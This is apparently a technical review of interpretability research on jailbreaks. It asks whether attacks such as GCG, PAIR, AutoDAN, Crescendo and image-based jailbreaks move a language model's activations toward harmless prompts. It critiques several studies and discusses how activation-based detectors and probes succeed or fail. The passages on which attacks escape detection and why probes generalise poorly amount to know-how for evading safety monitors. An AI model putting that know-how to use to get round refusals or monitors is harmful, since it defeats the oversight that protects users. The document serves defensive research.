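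| Model | GCG with early stopping | GCG without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 50% (40) | 24%, 39% (31) |
| Llama 2 13B | 17%, 53% (18) | 19%, 29% (18) |
| Llama 3 8B | 45%, 48% (60) | 43%, 48% (10) |
| Gemma 7B | 49%, 52% (60) | 51%, 50% (49) |
| Vicuna 7B | −14%, 8% (99) | 9%, 3% (94) |

The order holds on the Llama models, but the difference falls from 30 points to 15 on Llama 2 7B and from 36 to 10 on Llama 2 13B, so early stopping seems to have produced much of the original effect. The order reverses on Gemma and Vicuna.

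The change on Llama 2 13B also makes a threshold harder to defend, even for one attack on one model. GCG succeeded on 18 requests in each version of the experiment, but the successful prompts were on average 53% of the way along in one version and 29% in the other.

On Llama 3 8B, the number of successes dropped from 60 to 10, so many suffixes apparently worked at some point in the search but had stopped working by the end. For this model, successful and failed prompts may be only a few search steps apart, which would fit the small difference in position between the two groups.

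### The exceptions: Gemma and Vicuna

Lin and colleagues explain the Gemma exception by saying that the model's harmful and harmless anchors barely separate, so the direction between their centres isn't a good guide to harmfulness. They attribute the weak separation to Gemma being "not explicitly aligned during training", citing the report that accompanied the model's release.

That report, Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024), instead describes training the chat version on example answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide further training. Google DeepMind chose the example answers partly for safety. On about 400 prompts that tested basic safety, human raters preferred version 1.1 of the 7B chat model to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 more often than the reverse. Lin and colleagues' own baseline also suggests that Gemma had learned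 to refuse, since it gave harmful answers to only 4.8% of AdvBench requests with no jailbreak.

Limited safety training doesn't reliably make the anchors overlap, either. Most of the eight models that Zheng and colleagues mapped had not gone through extensive safety training. Without a safety prompt, OpenChat 3.5 complied with 67% of the harmful questions and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 with 65%, yet harmful and harmless questions were largely separable in both models. Lin and colleagues used the same questions as anchors.

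The first step of the explanation is more plausible. A direction between two overlapping groups is a poor measure of what distinguishes them, and Gemma's anchors overlap a good deal. But Lin and colleagues observed the overlap and the exception together in one model and didn't test whether one causes the other. Their figures fit the explanation only loosely. With early stopping, the GCG difference is 3 points on both Gemma and Llama 3 8B, even though Llama 3 8B's anchors separate well. For AutoDAN, the difference is 22 points on Gemma, which is larger than on Llama 3 8B. A proper test would measure both the overlap and the difference between failed and successful jailbreaks in a few dozen models.

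Gemma does contain a usable direction of this kind, since Arditi and colleagues' vector made it refuse the question about yoga. They could choose the layer for their vector, whereas Lin and colleagues looked only at the last layer, so the overlap may be partly due to the choice of layer.

Vicuna's results are harder to explain by an inability to distinguish the anchors, because Zheng and colleagues found them largely separable in Vicuna and seven other models, though on a slightly different map. In Vicuna, even the plain AdvBench requests sit 58% of the way toward the harmless centre. If position along the axis tracked what Vicuna will answer, it should comply with many of these requests, but it gave harmful answers to under 4% of them.

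A likely cause is that the anchor prompts are questions, while AdvBench's requests are commands. If the axis measured only harmfulness, plain harmful requests should land near 0% on every model. They land at 1% on Llama 2 13B but at 28% on Llama 3 8B. On Vicuna, the difference between questions and commands may outweigh the difference in harm. Adding harmless commands to the map would show how much of the displacement comes from this difference in form. It would also give a fairer baseline for the other models, where the same difference could explain some of each jailbreak's apparent movement toward the harmless centre.

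### Which token they measured

Lin and colleagues recorded the last layer's hidden state at "the last input text token", which could mean either the last instruction token or the last template token.

It most likely means the last template token. The published version of Lin and colleagues' paper says that the choice follows Zheng and colleagues, which the earlier version doesn't mention. Zheng and colleagues put every query into the model's chat template and took the last token of the resulting input. Zhao and colleagues also list that study among those that used the last template token. Some doubt remains because "text" could be read as excluding the template's markers.

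If this reading is right, the solid differences on Llama 2 may exist only because the model is about to answer the successful prompts. Some failed PAIR prompts may be close to the harmless centre for the same reason, since a model that gives an irrelevant answer has still accepted the prompt. This doesn't explain the results for Vicuna, which was about to answer nearly all of its GCG prompts even though they averaged only 8% of the way to the harmless centre.

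## Do other studies find the same shift?

Other researchers have found a similar shift using different attacks, test sets and models. Most compared successful jailbreak prompts with the same requests asked plainly, which tests whether jailbreaks shift a request toward the harmless prompts (claim 1). They rarely included failed jailbreak prompts, so they provide much less evidence that failed ones shift a request less (claim 2). The pattern also looks less uniform in some of their results than on Lin and colleagues' maps.

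### Four attacks, one direction

The closest replication comes from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests. They kept only the jailbreak prompts that HarmBench's own classifier counted as successful. For each attack $A$ and layer $l$, they averaged the change in activation over the $n$ remaining requests:

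$$\Delta_A^{l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[h^{l}(A(x)) - h^{l}(x)\right]$$

They then computed the cosine similarity between this average shift and $-r$, where $r$ is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, so $-r$ points toward the harmless prompts. Their anchors were 500 AdvBench requests and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set.

The average shifts of all four attacks lined up with $-r$ in all three models, at every layer except the earliest. As a baseline, Yu and colleagues randomly split the anchor prompts into two groups and took the difference between the groups' averages. The shifts were significantly closer to $-r$ than to this random direction.

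Movement can align with the axis far more than chance would predict even when little of it lies along the axis. Two random directions in Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096} \approx \pm 0.016$. A cosine of 0.1 would be far above that, but only 1% of the squared movement would lie along the axis, because that share is the square of the cosine.

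An average shift can also align with the axis much more closely than the individual shifts do. Suppose each jailbreak moves its request 1 unit along the axis and 5 units in a random direction perpendicular to it, chosen independently for each request. Each shift then has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.2$ with the axis. Averaged over 100 requests, the perpendicular movements mostly cancel, leaving about 0.5 units, so the average shift has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. A high cosine for the average therefore doesn't show that each prompt moved mainly toward the harmless group.

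The AutoDAN average for Llama 3 8B probably also comes from very few prompts. Yu and colleagues later tested the same attacks on a partly different set of 400 requests, and AutoDAN succeeded about 2% of the time on this model, compared with 27% for GCG and 30% for PAIR.

Gemma 7B behaved like the other two models in Yu and colleagues' study. This agrees with the distances Lin and colleagues measured, because their exception for Gemma involved failed PAIR prompts, and Yu and colleagues had no failed prompts to compare.

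Ball and colleagues averaged the change in activation for each type of jailbreak and compared these averages, without using a harmful–harmless axis. Every pair had a positive cosine, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so quite different jailbreaks move requests partly in the same direction. That shared direction need not be the harmful–harmless axis. If two shifts shared only their movement along that axis, each would need a cosine of about 0.7 with it for their cosine with each other to be 0.5 (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The wrappers' length and form could also explain some of the similarity.

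### Does a larger shift mean more success?

Ball and colleagues covered the widest range of jailbreaks, applying 25 types to 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They defined the harmfulness signal as the cosine between an activation and their harmfulness direction, and measured it only for successful prompts from the jailbreak types that worked reasonably well.

In the study's example of a plain harmful request to Vicuna 13B, the signal was very low at first, rose quickly toward the end of the request, stayed high as the refusal began and then declined. In its jailbreak examples, the signal was substantially lower at the end of the prompt. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the signal on average in most of the models, which supports claim 1.

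But the size of the drop didn't track how often a jailbreak worked. Two types, "distractors" and "poems", tended to lower the signal most. The table compares their attack success rates with those of two persona prompts, "evil_confidant" and "AIM".

| Jailbreak type | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distractors | 79% | 80% | 65% | 78% |
| poems | 33% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
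| evil_confidant | 84% | 88% | 97% | 65% |
| AIM | 97% | 93% | 98% | 68% |

Of the 13 jailbreak types in Ball and colleagues' main table, "poems" had the lowest success rate on Qwen1.5 14B and Vicuna 7B, and the second lowest on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, "evil_confidant" succeeded more than three times as often as "poems" but lowered the signal comparatively little. In the preliminary analysis in *LatentBreak*, one kind of successful attack barely moved the representation, which may be another case of success without much shift.

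Ball and colleagues measured the signal at the end of the prompt, which may explain part of this mismatch. Both "distractors" and "poems" mix the harmful request with harmless writing tasks, and in the published examples the last task is harmless. The signal could be low simply because the model has just processed a harmless request. The "evil_confidant" prompt, by contrast, ends with the harmful request. If this explanation is right, the signal in a "poems" prompt should rise at the harmful request and fall before the end.

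Even a real mismatch across jailbreak types wouldn't refute claim 2, which compares successful and failed prompts from the same attack. Suppose a model answers every request that moves at least halfway along the axis. One wrapper moves every request 60% of the way, so it always succeeds. Another moves 30% of requests 90% of the way and leaves the rest where they were, so it succeeds 30% of the time. The less effective wrapper then shows the larger shift among successful prompts, even though position alone determines every outcome. Detecting such a rule requires the failed prompts, which Ball and colleagues left out. Lin and colleagues' failed prompts are evidence against a single halfway threshold, since many of their failed PAIR prompts must have moved past it.

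The success rates also contain errors. On Qwen1.5 14B, the automated judges gave one type of jailbreak a success rate of 85%, but Ball and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had often only repeated the harmful question, so they excluded that type. The mismatch on Qwen would disappear only if a similar error affected most of the "evil_confidant" answers.

The weak effect on MPT 7B is harder to dismiss. Harmful and harmless questions were linearly separable in this model, as in the other three. Several jailbreaks succeeded on it more than 80% of the time, yet lowered the harmfulness signal much less than they did in the other models. MPT's refusals may depend less on this direction. If so, a jailbreak could succeed without lowering the signal much.

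Ball and colleagues also worried that their direction, computed at the end of the instruction, might capture the model's decision to refuse, so they repeated the analysis with the all-token direction. This gave smaller drops in most of the models. The drops may be smaller because part of the original drop reflected a weaker tendency to refuse, or because averaging over all tokens gives a noisier measure of harmfulness.

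Results from He and colleagues suggest that, on one model, attacks whose prompts still look safe in deeper layers succeed more often. They ran seven attacks and used probes to label the successful prompts safe or harmful at each layer. On Llama 2 7B, the probes labelled prompts from three attacks safe at every layer: CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM (which nests the request in another task) and DeepInception (which nests it in several levels of fiction). These three attacks also had the highest success rates, between 36% and 41%, while the other four ranged from 23% to 30%. If the probe labels and success rates were unrelated, the same three attacks would have the highest success rates only one time in 35.

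This pattern was picked out afterwards from seven attacks on one model, though, and a related measure gives a different result on Vicuna 7B. He et al. identified an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention term, whose output favours words that begin a compliant answer. On Vicuna 7B, DeepInception and ReNeLLM produced the strongest signals from this head but had the lowest success rates of the seven attacks, at 49% and 44%.

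### The same answer in two contexts

In all of these comparisons, the jailbreak prompt and the plain request have different wording, which could cause some of the movement. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* avoids this problem by comparing activations on identical text. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final answer from a successful Crescendo conversation and ran the model on it both after the full conversation and after a direct, single-turn request for the same thing. Any difference in the answer's activations must therefore come from the text before it.

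They did this for five successful conversations, on Llama 3 8B and on a version of it hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that turns a model's activations on harmful content at right angles to their original direction, so that the model can't continue the harmful answer.

In the hardened model, the answer's tokens mostly overlapped with the benign examples when the answer followed the conversation, and moved toward the harmful examples when it followed the direct request. In the original Llama 3 8B, the tokens moved slightly in the same directions, but the benign and harmful examples were barely separated on the map.

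The result is clearer in the hardened model partly because of its training. The benign and harmful examples on the map come from the two datasets used in circuit-breaker training, one for activations to preserve and one for activations to change, so the training itself forced the two groups apart. The finding that a Crescendo answer lands on the benign side of this boundary is useful, but it is weaker evidence about models without such training.

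Using classifiers trained on the full activations, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in both models, the share of answer tokens classified as harmful generally fell as they included more turns of the conversation. The largest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last turn to the final one, although one of the five conversations was an exception.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single turn contains explicitly harmful context, so the model stays in a benign region from one turn to the next and then complies. But the drop from one turn to two doesn't quite fit this account. The final turn lacks explicitly harmful context too, yet the answer looks more harmful after that turn alone than after the last two, so the earlier turns must contribute something. Their innocent subject matter may make the answer look benign, or any long conversation may move activations away from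 the single-turn examples used to train the classifiers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested what the earlier turns contribute. Removing the markers that divide the conversation into turns hardly changed the activations, so the text itself seems to matter more than who appears to have written it. When they stopped the final answer's tokens from attending to the model's earlier replies, the answer looked more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others, where the user's questions were probably responsible for the shift.

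The researchers acknowledge that it's hard to tell how much the classifiers are detecting harmfulness rather than some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the training examples. One could test this by putting an unrelated harmless conversation before the direct request. If the classifiers also labeled that answer benign, the effect would have little to do with how Crescendo leads up to the harmful question.

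### Early and late layers

The studies differ on where jailbreak prompts move as they pass through the model. On Yu and colleagues' maps, jailbreak prompts separate from the plain requests in early layers and move closer to the harmless instructions in later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the reverse for Llama 2 7B. On its maps, successful jailbreak prompts lie between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 5, move closer to the harmful group at layer 10 and are fully within it at layer 15.

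The maps for Llama 2 7B appear to show jailbreak prompts that the model represents as harmful by its middle layers but answers anyway. Wagle and colleagues instead interpret the maps as showing that attacks steer the model from a safe region into an unsafe one. But plain harmful requests also lie in the unsafe region, and He and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to none of the plain AdvBench requests, so being in that region can't be what makes an attack work.

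There are several reasons to give these maps less weight than Yu and colleagues' measurements:

- Starting point: each of Wagle and colleagues' pairs starts from a harmless prompt, and several of the jailbreaks begin with a harmless topic and then turn to a harmful one. Such prompts may become more harmful-looking as the model processes the second half. This doesn't tell us whether they look less harmful than the same request asked plainly.
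- Number of prompts: the caption gives 150 prompts per category, but the two experiments with reported outcomes produced only 46 successful attacks (4 out of 30 and 42 out of 500). Some of the points labelled as successful may have come from elsewhere or may not have been successes.
- Judging success: Wagle and colleagues generated only ten tokens of each answer. One answer they count as a success opens with "As a responsible and ethical AI language", although they report that it goes on to technical content. Any refusals that they counted as successes would naturally lie with the harmful requests.

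PCA also fits a new plane at each layer. Yu and colleagues warn that a component's sign is arbitrary, so groups can swap sides from one layer's map to the next. A prompt's position relative to the two groups is still meaningful within each map, but changes in its position between maps don't show movement through a single shared space.

The conflict with Yu and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. A jailbreak prompt can move toward the harmless group and still be closer to the harmful one, so it may count as a shift in their measurements while a probe labels it harmful. The probes used by He and colleagues labelled many successful AutoDAN and PAIR prompts harmful in the last layers of Llama 2 7B. In Lin and colleagues' results for the same model, successful AutoDAN prompts were on average almost exactly midway between the harmful and harmless centres, which fits this explanation, but successful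 PAIR prompts were on average 68% of the way to the harmless centre. The PAIR result may differ because the average comes from only six prompts, or because the two studies used different anchors.

Another possibility is that jailbreaks affect a step after the model recognizes harm. According to He and colleagues, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that jailbreaks disrupt the association between harmfulness and negative emotion in a model's intermediate layers. If so, a request could look harmful at one layer and still fail to produce the activations that normally lead to a refusal. A map of only that layer might not show the disruption.

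Wagle and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, but not along the harmful–harmless axis. They traced how features inside the model influence one another and measured how much the strongest paths changed between a harmless prompt and the jailbreak paired with it. Across 30 pairs, larger changes correlated with success (0.46, p = 0.010), while the overall difference between the two networks of features did not reliably predict it (0.21, p = 0.26). Only four of the attacks succeeded. In the larger experiment with 500 pairs, the path measure was exactly zero for every pair because the harmless prompt and the jailbreak had too few features in common to compare. The result therefore can't support or undermine claim 2.

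### When the model starts to answer

Most measurements stop at the end of the prompt, but a model can start with a refusal and still give a harmful answer. He et al. tracked the activations through the whole answer and showed one example per attack on Llama 2 7B. In the DeepInception example, the probe classified the activations as safe throughout, much as it did for a harmless prompt. In the AutoDAN example, the activations for the first few tokens looked like those of a refusal, and the model began by apologising. The refusal signal then faded, and the model helped with the harmful task.

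This explains how some successful prompts can look harmful at the last token. In one successful PAIR example, He and colleagues converted the activations into words and found only refusal words from the middle layers to the last. The last-token activation predicted the opening of the answer well enough, but the opening wasn't what made the jailbreak succeed.

He and colleagues also compared prompts that the model answered directly with those it first refused and then answered. At similar activation levels in the relevant attention heads, the second group scored as less safe on the probe. Both groups eventually succeeded, so this doesn't compare successful attacks with failed ones. But it suggests that activation-space position at the end of the prompt may predict whether the model opens with a refusal better than it predicts whether the attack eventually works.

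Studies draw the line between successful and failed prompts differently, which affects how the two groups compare. Lin and colleagues rejected any GCG or AutoDAN answer that contained a stock refusal phrase. An answer that began "Sorry, I cannot" and then gave the harmful information would probably have been a failure under their rule and a success under He and colleagues' rule. If prompts with such answers tend to lie nearer the harmful group, Lin and colleagues' rule would widen the gap between their successful and failed prompts. Scoring the same answers under both rules would show how much of the gap depends on this choice.

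He and colleagues put more weight on a correlation between the probe's safety score for a jailbreak prompt and the prompt's effect on two attention heads. One head promotes words that open a compliant answer, and the other promotes words of refusal. The correlation ranged from 0.64 on Vicuna 7B to 0.79 on Llama 2 7B. But some correlation would appear even if the heads had no special role in jailbreaks, because the two quantities aren't independent. He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words, then used those words to select the heads and score their output. Each head's output is also one of the terms that add up to the activation the probe classifies.

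The scores for individual attacks are less uniform than He and colleagues' summary that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the compliant one. They scaled the scores so that plain harmful requests give the refusal head a value of 1. On Llama 2 7B, successful DeepInception prompts reduced this to 0.10, but GCG and PAIR prompts left it at 0.9997. Both raised the compliance head's score from about zero to 0.98. At least in these two heads, GCG and PAIR seem to add a compliance signal without removing the refusal signal. A single axis from harmful to harmless would not distinguish adding a compliance signal from weakening the refusal signal.

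### Which models have researchers tested?

The table lists the models in the studies discussed in this section, and what each study compared with its successful jailbreaks.

| Study | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | The same requests asked plainly |
| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B | Plain harmful requests |
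| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and 13B | Plain harmful and harmless prompts |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and its hardened version | The same answers after direct requests |
| Wagle and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Plain harmful and harmless prompts on the maps; failed jailbreaks on other measures |

These models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They come from five model families, counting Vicuna as part of the Llama family because its developers made it by training Llama further. He et al. also found that the attention heads with the most influence on refusal and compliance are at the same positions in Llama 2 and Vicuna models of the same size. Agreement between Llama and Vicuna is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement between, say, Llama and Mistral.

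He et al. saw similar patterns in the 7B and 13B versions of each model, but a twofold difference in size is limited evidence about far larger systems, and they note that larger models may have different vulnerabilities. Steering experiments by Arditi et al. suggest that a direction of this kind exists in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but don't show how far successful jailbreak prompts move along it in models of that size.

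Neither the studies in the table nor Lin and colleagues' comparison measured a closed frontier model, which only the model's developer or an evaluator with access to its activations could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues left reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, for future work. Most of these studies measure only at the end of the prompt, but a reasoning model would have further chances to recognise a harmful request as it writes those steps.

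## Do jailbreak prompts join the harmless group or only move closer to it?

The studies so far measured how far jailbreak prompts move toward the harmless prompts, or how closely their movement follows the harmful–harmless axis. We can't tell from either measurement whether a jailbreak prompt ends up among the harmless prompts. A prompt can be more than halfway along the axis and still be far from both groups, as in the example with a third coordinate.

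If jailbreak prompts fully joined the harmless group, a detector that reads the model's activations couldn't distinguish them from harmless requests. Prompts that only move closer still have different activations, though the difference may be unrelated to harm.

### Nearness and membership

A jailbreak prompt belongs to the harmless group if its activation as a whole is no more unusual for that group than a typical harmless prompt's. Closeness along the axis is a single number and doesn't capture the whole activation.

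One measure of how unusual an activation is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how widely the group spreads in each direction:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Suppose the harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, with no correlation between the two. A prompt 10 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction, which is ordinary, but a distance of 10 if it lies in the second, which is extremely unusual.

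Another test is to train a classifier to distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. Researchers often report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a random jailbreak prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers have to test the classifier on new prompts, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 200 training prompts perfectly, even with random labels.

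A PCA map can provide good evidence that jailbreak prompts stay outside the harmless group, but only weak evidence that they join it. If a straight line separates two groups on the map, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space, because the map is a linear projection. But two groups that overlap on the map may still be distinguishable in the full space, as they were in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study.

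### Three groups in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and adding an image to a harmful request can make them answer it. Even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate of one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 28.13% on HADES, a set of harmful requests with accompanying images. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of image-and-text inputs: benign ones, harmful ones the model refused, and harmful ones it answered. The text of every harmful input in this comparison stated the request openly.

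On Wei and colleagues' PCA map of LLaVA's layer 19, the first component separates the benign inputs from both harmful groups, the refused inputs and the successful jailbreaks. The second component separates those two groups from each other. The jailbreaks therefore stayed on the harmful side of the first component. Linear probes also distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Wei and colleagues draw the same conclusion for ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

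They also report that jailbreaks lie closer to the average jailbreak activation than refused or benign inputs do. This adds little, since members of almost any group tend to be closer to their own average than outsiders are.

Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction that runs from the average activation of refused inputs to the average activation of jailbreaks. To measure an image's effect, they subtracted the activation for the text alone from the activation for the text with its image, then calculated how much of this change lay along the jailbreak direction. Neither end of that direction is the benign group, so a large shift along it doesn't show that the input moved toward harmless ones.

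The cosine between the change caused by the image and the jailbreak direction tended to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign inputs. At a cosine of 0.3, only 9% of the squared length of the change lies along the jailbreak direction, so most of the change is in other directions. Wei and colleagues computed the jailbreak direction from HADES, but it still separated jailbreaks from refused inputs in other datasets, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers.

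The three-group result may depend on the text being openly harmful. According to Wei and colleagues, earlier work by Zou and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues found that vision-language models struggled to distinguish benign inputs from those whose harmful content appeared only in the image. Wei and colleagues reasonably object to using such inputs to isolate the effect of an image, because rewriting the text could itself cause the jailbreak and a model may be unable to infer an abstract harm such as fraud from a picture. But many text jailbreaks also reword or conceal the harmful request, so they may resemble harmless prompts more than Wei and colleagues' openly harmful inputs do.

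### Prompts that fit neither group

JBShield is a detector that looks for signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking in a model's activations. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-examined it on Llama 3 8B and proposed a detector that tests more directly whether a prompt belongs to the harmless or harmful group. The new detector computes the cosine between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to each of two groups, one of 100 plain harmless prompts and one of 100 plain harmful prompts. If both distances exceed a threshold, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. Derya and Sunar set the threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

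At layer 18, 164 prompts from a variant of GCG lay between the harmless and harmful groups, and by layer 32 they had moved toward the harmful one. Their median distance from the nearer group was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both new harmless and new harmful prompts. The detector flagged all 164 and had an AUROC of 0.994.

These prompts fit neither group, but they're an unusually easy case. The attack optimised them directly against the model's alignment with the refusal direction, which the detector also measures, and this may explain their odd profile. Results for standard attacks varied more. With 50 prompts per attack, the detector flagged every prompt from five of nine attacks, but only 88% of those from standard GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR.

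PAIR provides the best evidence that jailbreak prompts join the harmless group, but it is inconclusive. Derya and Sunar attribute PAIR's low detection rate to its fluent rewriting, which they say produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. The 21 PAIR prompts that escaped detection were within the normal range on all 15 numbers. But because the detector uses the smaller of the two distances, some of them may have resembled ordinary harmful prompts instead. Reporting the two distances separately would settle this.

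PAIR prompts still don't match the reference prompts as a group. The detector flagged 29 of the 50, but it should have flagged only two or three if they matched. An attack's prompts can therefore differ from the harmless group as a whole even when many of them individually fall within it, at least on the features that the detector uses. Those features are 15 numbers derived from one direction per layer, so the prompts it didn't flag might still differ from harmless ones elsewhere in the activation.

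### When attacks overlap with harmless prompts

The main visual evidence that jailbreak prompts join the harmless group comes from PCA plots by Dang and colleagues, in which some jailbreak families overlap with benign prompts. Their t-SNE maps show a similar overlap. The arrangement changed depending on which benign prompts were used (harmless instructions, school maths problems, general requests from AlpacaEval or a mixture), and no single region contained all the attacks.

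The PCA plots differ partly because Dang and colleagues fitted a new projection for each benign set. The choice of benign set also affects what counts as joining the harmless group. A jailbreak built around a fictional scene may be far from every maths problem but close to an ordinary request for a short story, so whether it has joined the group depends on whether the group includes story requests.

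The overlap is harder to interpret for two reasons. Dang and colleagues averaged activations over up to the first eight steps of the model's answer, so a jailbreak prompt and a benign one may overlap because the model has begun similar replies. The plots also label jailbreaks by family rather than by whether they succeeded. Without a defence, the model blocked none of the attacks that hid the request in a cipher but 60% of those from GCG, so the points for some families probably mix refusals with harmful answers. Plotting these outcomes separately would show whether the overlap comes mainly from successful jailbreaks.

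### What a detector may have learned

If a detector can reliably distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, the two groups differ. But the difference could be length, style or odd tokens, and the model might represent all of these without representing the request as harmful.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found clear separation between jailbreak and benign prompts in eight models. At each layer, they stacked the activations into a three-way table of prompts, tokens and activation dimensions, then used tensor decomposition to summarise each prompt in 20 numbers. A simple classifier trained on these numbers distinguished the two kinds of prompt well, even in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that models encode "adversarial intent" soon after they start processing the input.

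A simpler explanation for the early separation may be that it reflects the prompts' style more than their harmfulness. Most of the jailbreaks used personas, role-play or explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and such prompts have a recognisable style. On plain prompts, He and colleagues' probes became reliable only after several layers, whereas the signal for jailbreaks is already strong in the earliest ones.

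Three of the eight models were base models, trained to continue text but given no safety training, so the separation in them can't depend on learned refusals. It could reflect harm, which these models could represent because their training text describes it, or the difference between a role-play script and an ordinary question. A separate group of plain harmful requests would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Kadali and Papalexakis didn't include one.

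In *TERM*, Dang and colleagues chose which layer to monitor by comparing harmful requests with school maths problems, using a score for how widely the model spreads its attention. At some layers, the score separated the two sets almost perfectly. But harmful requests and maths problems differ in topic, format and purpose, so the separation could reflect any of these.

Derya and Sunar's results raise the same problem. Their detector flagged every jailbreak prompt written in Zulu or in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. Its reference prompts were plain instructions and requests, so it might well flag a harmless question in Zulu too. The 5% false-alarm rate doesn't cover that case, because Derya and Sunar calculated it from plain prompts.

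A classifier that has learned surface features tends to fail when those features change. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious prompts and found over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets as the training data. On new datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, sometimes to near zero. Random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so near-zero accuracy means that the probe put almost every prompt in the wrong class. The paper suggests that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

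### Controls for the wrapper

The control suggested earlier, putting harmless requests in the same wrappers as harmful ones, can distinguish several effects a wrapper might have. The table illustrates three of them with invented positions along the axis, where 0% is the average plain harmful request and 100% is the average plain harmless one.

| Request | Moves every request equally | Moves only harmful requests | Draws every request to the middle |
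|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain harmless | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, in the wrapper | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmless, in the wrapper | 150% | 100% | 50% |

The usual map shows only the top three rows, which are the same in all three columns. If the wrapper moves every request equally, the harmful and harmless versions stay 100 points apart and are as easy to tell apart along the axis as before. If it moves only harmful requests, the gap halves. If it moves everything to the middle, the gap disappears.

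The same control provides a fairer test of whether jailbreak prompts join the harmless group, because a long role-play prompt will probably look unusual next to short, plain questions even if it asks for nothing harmful. Researchers should train a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests *in the same wrapper*, then test it on new requests. If it does no better than chance, that is good evidence that the jailbreak prompts have joined the harmless prompts of that form. If it does well, the activations still carry information about which requests are harmful, however far both groups are from plain questions.

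A different control is to add neutral text to a harmful request until it is as long as the jailbreak prompt. If the lengthened request moves just as far along the axis but the model still refuses it, then the movement can't explain why the jailbreak works, and the added length can account for it. The neutral text should also go in the same place as the jailbreak's added text, since activations at the end of a prompt may depend heavily on the text just before it.

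*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) constructs the kind of prompts the first control needs. It varies a request's goal separately from its framing and includes harmless goals in fictional framings. In one example, the user asks how to prevent piracy of one's own work and presents the question as research for a film script. A detector that flagged this prompt would be responding to the framing, since the goal is harmless.

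Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* partly controls for the wrapper by adding a learned suffix to each of 800 harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B. The model refused 752 and gave harmful answers to 47. Both groups had suffixes, so the presence of a suffix can't explain any difference between them. On new examples, a detector separated harmful answers from refusals with an AUROC of 0.960, but only 14 of those examples were harmful answers.

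However, Xu measured the first eight tokens of the response. By then the model has usually begun either to refuse or to answer, so some separation is unsurprising. The harmful answers were also about as distinct from answers to benign requests as from refusals. The squared distance between group averages, relative to the spread within the groups, was 0.253 for harmful and benign answers, 0.275 for harmful answers and refusals, and 0.568 for refusals and benign answers. These figures are consistent with the harmful answers lying between the other two groups, but the benign requests had no suffixes, so the remaining distance from the benign answers could come from the suffixes or from the harmful content.

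If we treat the image as the wrapper, Wei and colleagues' experiments partly cover both controls. Their benign inputs also had images but barely moved along the jailbreak direction, and refused harmful inputs moved less than successful ones. The presence of an image therefore can't explain the shift by itself, although the benign images also differed in content from the harmful ones.

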